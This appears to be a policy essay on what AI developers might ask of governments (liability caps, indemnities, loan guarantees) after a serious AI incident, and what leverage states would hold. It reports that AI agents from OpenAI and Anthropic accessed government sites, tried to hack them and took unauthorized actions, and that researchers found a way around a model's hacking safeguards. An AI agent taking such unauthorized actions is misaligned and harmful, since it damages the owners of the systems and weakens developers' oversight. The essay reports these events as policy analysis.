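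OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had read public data on American government websites in unexpected ways (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). The agents had also tried to hack an Education Department site, according to the headline of DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

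Anthropic paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause of the same kind of training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the company's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, but that the company didn't write to the government until September 10, and then sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (AAP, 2026) reports that the company later apologized, promised an Australian task force and offered to help the government by paying for its work with credits from a $1 billion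 fund.

Australia considered criminal charges after OpenAI's Medicare breach, but it was unclear whether the agent had broken any Australian law (McGuirk, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government instead announced a regulator that could penalize developers for failing to report incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models. It also agreed to consider a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027.

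In the United States, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) demanded a list of every incident and called for mandatory independent audits. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI's own security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice and that the company had let the tests continue. Neither letter was binding. Four days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' visits to American government sites, President Trump signed the voluntary accord with the leading developers.

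Press accounts and official letters describe no request by either company for public money or legal protection over the breaches. The companies had little reason to ask. The airlines in 2001 and PG&E in 2019 sought state help because they faced claims they could not pay or lenders who were about to withdraw, and the 2026 breaches caused neither problem. The developers asked for rules instead, and Amodei and Altman took that request to the UN Security Council.

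### If one developer's model causes mass harm

Suppose an AI agent shuts down equipment in dozens of hospitals, hundreds of people die, and investigators trace the failure to one developer's model. The closest precedents are BP and PG&E. Both companies needed predictable liabilities, because lenders avoid a company whose debts nobody can estimate. The developer would probably offer a compensation fund with an agreed total, pay into it over several years, and ask officials to help steer victims to the fund instead of the courts.

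After a serious incident, an AI developer and its rivals would more plausibly ask for protection against the next incident than for a cap on what the developer already owed, and they would argue that investors and insurers would otherwise leave. Congress gave the airlines a cap on existing liability after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but outsiders had carried out those attacks. The companies that caused their own disasters did not get one. BP gave up the cap it had, California's wildfire fund paid nothing to the people of Paradise, and the cap on nuclear liability had been in place for 22 years when Three Mile Island melted down.

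The argument about insurers has some force. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. A developer would have to pay any damages beyond that from its own assets. Once those ran out, it would be judgment-proof, meaning courts couldn't collect the rest, and victims would go uncompensated unless the state paid them.

After a serious incident, a developer might ask for an indemnity, a promise by the state to pay claims against the company. American law already allows agencies to indemnify contractors whose defense work is unusually hazardous, so a developer that sold models to the military could seek an indemnity under that law. The case is harder to make for ordinary commercial products. Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risk where the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines or renewable energy.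 Developers would probably answer that the country needs its AI industry to stay ahead of China's, the argument OpenAI used against state laws in 2025.

A cap or an indemnity from Congress would also leave AI developers exposed to foreign lawsuits, which the airlines hardly had to think about. An AI model serves customers in many countries at once, and an American law can't stop an Australian or German court from awarding damages against the developer's local business. Tran points to the nuclear liability conventions as one way to limit this exposure. But those are treaties, and governments competing over AI have less reason to sign one that limits what foreign developers owe their citizens.

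### Sharing the bill with rivals

Proposals for a common fund already exist, and several borrow from nuclear law. Tran lists the features that could carry over: liability without fault, a rule that sends all claims to one responsible company, and a pool that compensates victims. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that the leading developers share liability for any catastrophe costs that the responsible company can't pay.

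Trout doubts that sharing the bill after an accident is enough. American reactor owners have had to do that since 1975, but they did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective inspection body until Three Mile Island. He would have lawmakers require the few biggest developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is insuring AI, though it did not fund this research. His claim that developers won't buy enough cover unless the law makes them is still plausible, because companies that underestimate a risk see no need to insure against it.

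Some invented numbers show why developers might resist. Let five developers each carry $2 billion of insurance and each promise up to $6 billion after an incident at any of them. The fund for one incident is then

2 + 5 × 6 = $32 billion.

A $60 billion disaster would leave $28 billion of harm unpaid. The developer at fault would owe $6 billion, and its four rivals would owe $24 billion between them. Each developer would owe a fifth of the pool's payments, while the owner of a single American reactor pays only about 1 percent of the nuclear pool. AI developers would therefore watch one another far more closely than reactor owners do, but they would also fight much harder to stay out. The developer that had just caused a disaster would want the pool most, and the others would want it only after deciding that they could cause the next one.

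AI developers also have a reason to cooperate because they share a reputation. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. He sees the beginnings of a nuclear-style inspection body in the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint safety organization, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

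Inspection by rivals could also correct honest mistakes. Imagine five developers each deciding whether a dangerous type of model is safe to release, and each having a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking so. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The true figure would be lower than 41 percent, because the developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes, but it would still be above 10 percent. A shared inspector who could veto a release would lower the risk, even if the inspector were less reliable than the developers. In the example, an inspector who wrongly approved the model 20 percent of the time, independently of the developers' errors, would cut the risk from 41 percent to about 8 percent.

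### If attackers use AI and every developer is a suspect

Suppose that hackers use AI models to shut down part of the electricity grid, and nobody can tell for weeks whose models they used. The airlines in 2001 are the better guide to this case, because a crime by outsiders had exposed weak security that the industry itself ran. Developers would say, fairly, that the attackers were to blame. They would also say that no single company could have prevented the attack, which is less certain.

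AI developers would probably first ask for one set of federal rules, because states would not wait for Congress. In September, Newsom signed an order on AI oversight that included the possible use of a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to Maxwell. OpenAI and Google had already asked Washington to override state rules, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some. An attack would make this request more urgent, but it would also make a voluntary federal scheme, like the one OpenAI proposed in 2025, much harder to defend. The developers would therefore probably have to accept binding rules in exchange, as the carmakers did in 2009.

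Developers would also want permission to cooperate, because competitors who agree to delay a product or refuse certain customers risk breaking antitrust law, even when their reason is safety. Trout thinks that a government-backed insurance mandate could protect such agreements by having the industry set its safety practices through the insurer. An antitrust exemption from Congress would be quicker but more dangerous for customers, because companies that may legally agree to slow down can also use the agreement to keep prices up.

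Any request for liability cover would depend on how insurers responded. After September 11, property insurers stopped covering terrorism and lenders stopped financing large buildings, which led Congress to act. If insurers excluded AI-related losses after an attack, hospitals and banks might have to stop using the models or use them uninsured. Those customers would then lobby for a government backstop alongside the developers, which would make the request far more respectable than one from the developers alone. Altman described roughly this situation in 2025 when he said the government ends up as the insurer of last resort.

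Congress also created a narrower kind of protection in 2002, when it let the Homeland Security Department approve anti-terrorism products and limit their sellers' liability after an attack. AI developers could ask for the same treatment for models that pass a government test. The plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had published by July 2026 all included independent testing before release. If passing also protected a developer in court, the test would work like the safety certificate of California's utilities. Like the certificate, it would not guarantee safety. Edison held a valid certificate when the Eaton Fire started.

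### If the money stops

A financial crash would produce the most familiar requests. OpenAI has committed to spend an average of about $175 billion a year, close to its forecast for total sales in 2030. Until then it depends on investors, lenders and suppliers who are willing to wait. Companies can renegotiate or cancel such commitments, and OpenAI would surely try. But its suppliers have borrowed and built because of those commitments, so cancelling them would shift the financial problem to the suppliers.

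Most of the likely requests already exist in writing. OpenAI presented the tax credits, loans and guarantees it sought in 2025 as help for building in good times, but it could ask for the same help in a crisis and give a different reason.

Loan guarantees would be especially attractive because they appear to cost the government nothing. A federal guarantee that let a data center's owner refinance $10 billion of debt at 5 percent instead of 9 percent would save the owner $400 million a year, and the government would spend nothing unless the owner defaulted.

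AI developers would probably also ask for public contracts. Trout counts favorable loans and contracts among the ways a state can help a critical industry recover without calling it a bailout. Federal money for cleaning up Three Mile Island came largely as research funding. The government could similarly buy years of computing capacity for defense or science. The computing would be useful, and the money would also repay the industry's lenders. Officials who had promised not to bail out AI companies would find such a contract easier to explain than a loan.

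Developers might not be the first to ask for help. When Enron was failing, its bankers phoned the Treasury, and much of the public money in AIG's rescue went to banks that had bought credit protection from it. Data center owners and their lenders would have as much to lose as the developers, and they have closer ties to the banks and insurers whose troubles worry officials.

### Too big to fail, or easy to replace?

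Trout sets two conditions for what he calls charity hazard in AI, the moral hazard of expecting free public help. A catastrophe must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as critical enough to prop up. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the disasters that experts warn about. He thinks the second comes closer to being met each year, as administrations of both parties come to see AI as vital to security and the economy. He adds that the state can also spare a developer costs by containing the damage or supporting the victims, even if it doesn't rescue an insolvent firm.

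David Sacks argues that rivals would replace a failed AI developer. He is probably right about a developer that fails only because it runs out of money. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so if it failed, a rival could rent the same servers and its customers could move. Spirit Airlines closed in 2026, and the state did not rescue it.

The breaches of 2026 weaken his argument as it applies to safety failures. Agents from two leading developers misbehaved in similar ways within months of each other. If a serious incident came from a flaw in methods that all the developers share, officials might have to restrict every developer, leaving no safe rival to take over.

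Trout also makes a point that weakens his own worry. Anyone who expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to bring a regulatory backlash should think a bailout less likely, because the two partly exclude each other. But both could still happen. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 billion if the state did nothing, a rescue would save it $70 billion, and a backlash of bans and lost customers would cost it another $50 billion. The developer would lose $30 billion with a rescue alone and $80 billion with both.

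| What the state does | Developer's loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Rescue only | 30 |
| Backlash only | 150 |
| Rescue and backlash | 80 |

If the developer expects one or the other but never both, and thinks a rescue has probability *q*, its expected loss is 30*q* + 150(1 − *q*). This is less than the 100 it would lose if the state stayed out only when *q* is above about 42 percent, so a developer that thinks a rescue is unlikely has more reason to be careful than it would otherwise. But if both come, it loses only 80, so the moral hazard remains.

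The earlier cases suggest that state help and tougher regulation often both come, but at different speeds. The banks received public capital in October 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010. The owner of Three Mile Island received federal money for the clean-up while regulators kept its undamaged reactor shut. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and found little charity toward the companies at fault, though they did rely on the government's emergency services. His point therefore holds best for a developer that plainly caused the harm, and least well for a financial crash, where a rescue comes within days and the anger comes later.

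### Who would turn the help down

Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would want different things after a serious incident because they are funded differently. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earned about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta also pays for its models out of a very profitable business. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors.

In a crash, Alphabet and Meta would be in the position of Delta in 2002 or Ford in 2008. They could borrow privately, would not want the conditions attached to public loans, and might buy a failing rival cheaply. They might even oppose aid to the others, as the chairman of General Motors opposed Chrysler's loan guarantees in 1979 and the big airlines opposed help for the budget airlines in 2026. AI companies would be unlikely to ask for the same things, except for tax credits that every company could use.

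A cap on liability, by contrast, would help the richest companies most. Suppose an incident causes $80 billion of harm and the law caps what a developer owes at $20 billion. A company that could have paid in full saves $60 billion. A developer whose assets would fetch only $30 billion in bankruptcy saves $10 billion, because bankruptcy had already limited its loss. The richest companies also have the weakest claim to public sympathy, so they could let smaller developers ask for the cap.

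The grades below rate how likely AI developers are to make each request, whether or not the state would agree. A high grade means developers have already asked for something similar, or most industries in the same position did.

| Scenario | Request | Likeliest to ask | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's model causes mass harm | An agreed total for claims, paid over years | The developer at fault | High |
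| | A cap on liability for future incidents | The whole industry | High |
| | A cap on claims from the incident itself | The developer at fault | Low |
| | An indemnity | Developers with military contracts | Medium |
| | A common fund | The developer at fault, then others | Medium |
| | Backing for an industry inspection body | The rivals | Medium |
| Attackers use AI | One federal law that overrides state rules | The whole industry | High |
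| | Permission to coordinate on safety | The leading developers | Medium |
| | A public backstop for insurers | Customers and insurers, with developers | Medium |
| Financial crash | Tax credits, loans and guarantees | Developers that depend on outside capital, and their suppliers | High |
| | Public contracts for computing | The same companies | Medium |
| | A rescue of one named developer | Its lenders | Low |

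The evidence is strongest for a request for federal rules, because developers made that request in 2026 after incidents that hurt almost nobody. Among the requests graded medium, the common fund has the weakest evidence. Reactor owners accepted a common fund because Congress was withdrawing public cover they already had, and AI developers have no such cover to lose.

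## How strong would the state's hand be after a serious AI incident?

The American government would have to agree to most of these requests, from liability caps to loan guarantees. The best evidence of what officials could demand in return comes from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after releasing them, although neither had caused any known harm.

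### Eighteen days in June

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models before release. The order made this voluntary and ruled out compulsory licenses. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few organizations that defend computer systems. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to stop customers from using that ability in attacks.

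Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Officials could not persuade Anthropic to pause the models, an administration official told Axios for its June *Scoop* (2026). On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that no foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use either model without an export license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the license requirement the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

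Two weeks later officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 they lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious activity, and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). In its own announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

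The White House treated OpenAI more gently. In late June it asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners that officials had approved. OpenAI agreed and called the step voluntary, but said it should not become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Sol's general release followed in July. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost its models.

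### Stopping a model and judging it

The June controls are strong evidence that the American government can take a model off the market within hours, without a new law, a court order or proof of harm. It would probably have at least as much power after a disaster. The controls are much weaker evidence that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Much of the evidence against Fable 5 came from other companies. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputes this, saying that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also says that researchers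 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, officials withdrew a model whose safeguards their own experts rated highly.

The June 12 letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, said the Trump administration had hired no experts because it had earlier dismissed the risks. He called its approach "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan had worked for the other party, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, was critical too. He thought officials were probably overreacting to legitimate concerns. Ball also had an interest, because he was about to join OpenAI.

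The testing of Sol was more orderly. Government researchers examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). That was practical, but officials relied partly on the developer to understand its product, as they had at first with BP's well in 2010.

Poor judgment makes the power to stop releases less useful as a deterrent. Suppose a forced withdrawal costs a developer $1 billion, and officials stop 40 percent of careless releases and 30 percent of careful ones. Being careful then saves the developer only

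(0.4 − 0.3) × $1 billion = $100 million

on average. If good testers stopped 80 percent of careless releases and 5 percent of careful ones, it would save $750 million. The penalty is the same in both cases, but in the first a developer has little reason to spend money on safety.

The companies responded by asking for a formal process. According to The Next Web, executives told Politico that case-by-case control was doing them more harm than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Yet industry representatives were afraid to push the White House for clarity, in case it answered with export controls.

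That fear helps the government bargain, but it could also discourage developers from reporting flaws in their own models, since they now know that a report could close the product overnight. Critics also worry that officials could favor some companies, because officials published no criteria and offered no appeal. The Pentagon had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months before the June order, and the public record doesn't settle whether the dispute influenced it.

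Officials did not claim the power they had used. When Sol's limits ended, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". That was consistent with the executive order, but Anthropic had just lost its best models for 18 days. A developer facing a longer ban would have more reason to challenge it in court, but the AIG case suggests that a challenge could take years and bring the company nothing.

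### The state's slower levers

The government is also a large customer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts but did not give in, and in May investors valued it at $965 billion. So procurement alone seems to give the government moderate leverage. Bove suggests that the planned sale of shares gave Anthropic a stronger reason to end the dispute, because investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

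Developers also need electricity and building permits. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists the federal help they already get, including tax credits, support for sales abroad and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power Microsoft's data centers. Officials could withhold such help after an incident, but that would slow future models and do nothing about one already in use. Withholding it would also mostly hurt data center owners, who may have had no part in the incident. And federal officials can't use every permit as leverage, because states and local governments issue many of them.

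The Federal Trade Commission can act without new legislation when a company treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, which would ease the shortage of information. But consumer-protection law is better suited to broken promises than to a hospital shutdown caused by a company that had promised nothing.

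Lawsuits by victims may be the largest threat AI developers face, and only legislators can remove it in advance. Congress could therefore offer a cap on future liability in exchange for compulsory testing, much as California offered its utilities a cap in return for safety duties. If Congress grants the cap first and leaves the duties for a later law, it will lose its strongest leverage, as it did with airline security in 2001.

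### What the developers hold

The June controls also hurt the government. Federal agencies, network defenders and companies that run essential infrastructure were among the first users it allowed back. An official had told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government's security was stronger, but Mythos 5 was one of the best tools for improving it. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

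The military relies on AI more heavily. According to the Open Markets Institute, American forces in the war with Iran used a Palantir targeting system that relied on Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. The Pentagon could in time replace Claude with a rival's model, so this reliance gives one developer limited protection. It protects the industry as a whole much better, because the military would have no good substitute after an incident that discredited every leading model.

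AI companies' share of the economy would matter most in a financial crash. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for over 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The Open Markets Institute points to later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to GDP that year. Imported chips may explain part of the gap, since spending on imports doesn't add to GDP. Either way, the spending is large. In Senate testimony, West (2026) said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $130.65 billion in data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier.

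Officials' fears about the economy could influence a rescue more than AI's true share of growth does. In November 2025, David Sacks promised that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of growth and that a reversal "would risk recession", adding, "We can't afford to go backwards." He was not asking for a bailout, but anyone who believes his recession warning has good reason to doubt his promise.

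The Open Markets Institute replies that technology companies, unlike banks, don't hold deposits and can go through ordinary bankruptcy. They also employ few people. Nvidia and Alphabet together had about 230,000 workers when the report came out, fewer than General Motors had in 2008. This argument is strong for developers but weaker for their lenders. Ramzanali notes that the money behind data centers comes partly from pension funds and life insurers, through private loans that outsiders can't easily examine. The big AI, cloud and chip companies also own parts of each other, so trouble at one could spread. He distinguishes a bust that mainly hurts the technology industry from an economy-wide crash, and officials might not know for weeks which one they faced.

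Developers would also warn that China could overtake the United States. The Open Markets Institute answers that generative AI is too unreliable to have much strategic value. That answer looks weaker now, because within months the government was treating one model's hacking ability as too dangerous for foreigners to use. But if the technology is strategic, the state needs the models, engineers and computers to keep working, and it can secure those while the shareholders lose everything, as it did with General Motors.

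The developers' bargaining position therefore depends on the kind of crisis.

| Factor | One developer's model causes mass harm | Attackers use AI, and nobody knows whose | Financial crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm officials fear from refusing help | Low if rivals' models are safe | Medium, if insurers withdraw | High |
| Developers' alternative to a deal | Weak: officials can stop their models | Weak for all of them | Good for Alphabet and Meta, poor for OpenAI and Anthropic |
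| Likely timing of conditions | Before any help | In the same law | Partly after the money |
| Officials' ability to check claims | Poor without outside testers | Very poor at first | Partial: many loans are private |
| State's hand | Strong | Strong on rules, weaker on liability | Weak at first |

The grades apply to an incident that doesn't set off a crash. If an incident did set off a crash, officials would want to punish and support the same companies at once, and fear of a recession could lead them to weaken the safety conditions.

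### Shares as control, and as something to protect

Public ownership could strengthen the state's position, because a large shareholder can vote to stop a dangerous project without relying on export law. This works only if the shares carry votes and officials are willing to use them. The Treasury did not use its majority stake in General Motors to pursue wider policy goals. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 would give the government little control even if officials wanted it.

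Ownership also makes it harder to refuse a rescue, and the earlier bargaining example can show by how much. There, a rescue cost the state 30 and raised the firm's value by 60, and officials who could limit the damage from a collapse to 10 would refuse to help for free. Now suppose the state already owns a share *s* of the firm. It would rescue the firm for nothing whenever

10 + 60*s* > 30,

which is true once *s* passes one third. With 5 percent, the left side is only 13, and the refusal still holds. With half of the company, the share Senator Sanders proposed to take, it is 40, so the state would pay for the rescue to protect its own investment.

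A small stake therefore brings the state little control or temptation, but both grow substantially as the stake does. The same applies to safety. If officials halted a model and OpenAI lost a third of the $852 billion at which investors valued it, a 5 percent public stake would lose about $14 billion. That is little compared with a national disaster, but it might matter when the case for a halt is doubtful.

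Shares that the government takes during a rescue don't distort officials' decisions beforehand. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but he says that any financial relief should come with comparable public benefits, such as equity. Warrants would provide such a benefit, as long as the government sells them soon after the recovery.

### Promises to let them fail

In November 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote, "No AI company is too big to fail," and said there would be no bailout at taxpayers' expense (Schiff, 2026). He planned a Senate resolution to that effect, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

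House Democrats had introduced a more detailed version on October 29. In it, Casar (2026) and 12 colleagues oppose emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, capital from the Treasury, debt guarantees and the use of the fund that rescued money market funds in 2008. They want failing AI companies to go through bankruptcy and federal help to go to the people a crash would harm. The resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*) and will expire with the current Congress in January. But Democrats won the House in November, and Maxine Waters, a co-sponsor of the resolution, is expected to lead the Financial Services Committee (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*).

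Neither pledge solves the commitment problem. Congress lifted its own legal ban on guaranteeing money market funds when the next crisis came, and a resolution is even easier to ignore. The House text also applies mainly to "insolvent" firms, meaning those that owe more than they own. Companies in trouble nearly always say they are solvent and only short of cash. The Open Markets Institute recalls that many people at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers insisted on this to the end. The text also would not clearly stop Congress from capping a solvent developer's liability.

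A public promise not to rescue companies can still make a rescue more embarrassing, which gives officials some reason to demand better terms. The House resolution's commitment to workers and retirees is more useful. If they have support, letting a company fail does less damage, so a refusal to rescue it is easier to believe.

### Preparing the terms

The Open Markets Institute wants to make failure less harmful. It suggests a faster bankruptcy process for financial firms, in which ownership passes immediately from shareholders to creditors while the business keeps running. It would also require the most important financial firms either to break up or to hold far more capital. These measures address the commitment problem directly. The difficulty is political, because banks would probably fight such a law, as they fought the Dodd-Frank Act.

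Ramzanali argues that Congress should debate its reforms before a crash, because legislators in a hurry drop anything that takes time to design. His proposals include more generous unemployment insurance, a new regulator for AI and digital markets, and a law to separate companies that build AI models from those that own data centers. He would also turn data centers that lose their customers into a public computing service.

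The plan has weaknesses. If the government pays $10 billion for a data center that would sell for $4 billion, $6 billion of public money goes to its owners and lenders, so a public cloud could amount to a bailout. The list also includes a ban on surveillance-based advertising, which has little to do with a crash caused by overinvestment and is the kind of addition Romano criticizes in crisis laws.

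Congress could instead set the terms of any future help in advance. A standing law might require a developer that accepts federal money or a cap on its liability to issue stock warrants, admit outside testers and report incidents promptly. Congress could waive these terms in a crisis too, but it would have less reason to do so than with a ban on help, because strict terms still allow a rescue. A promise of help on strict terms is therefore easier to believe than a promise of no help. The terms would still have to be acceptable to the companies the state most wants to join, such as Alphabet and Meta, or they would stay out.

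For incidents that involve no money, the state would have to attach its conditions to permission to release models. Anthropic's June promises are a starting point, but they came from one company under pressure, and Anthropic said the rules should become law and apply equally to all leading developers. In September Semafor reported that senators from both parties were still drafting a bill. One of them, Ted Cruz, said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out the kind of hacking risk that led to the June controls.

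Expert staff are probably the cheapest preparation. They could check a developer's warnings about the damage its collapse would cause, and they would help the state use its power to stop models more accurately. They would already be in place when an incident happened, so their usefulness would depend on the budget rather than on a promise. But governments cut supervisors in quiet years, as the Federal Reserve planned to do in 2026, and developers can hire staff away, as OpenAI hired Ball. A dedicated fee on developers might protect the budget better than yearly spending bills, but it could make the regulator lenient, as fees did with the thrift supervisor.

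### A country with no leading developer

Most governments would face an AI incident without these powers. Lutnick's letter cut off foreign governments and companies, including America's allies, and none of them had a part in the decision. Australia, whose health-statistics portal an OpenAI agent entered in June, can fine a company's local business, stop buying its products and block its service. But a developer that finds Australia's rules too expensive could leave and lose only a small part of its sales. The European Union's market is much larger, so leaving it would cost more. Smaller countries could improve their position by agreeing on common rules.

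Governments outside the United States have one advantage over Washington, because they have little reason to rescue an American developer. Australia would suffer if its hospitals lost a model they relied on, but it could pay for a replacement from another company without saving OpenAI's shareholders, so its refusal to rescue OpenAI would be easy to believe. Its threats would be weaker than Washington's, because it could block a model at home but could not stop the developer from training the next one in the United States.
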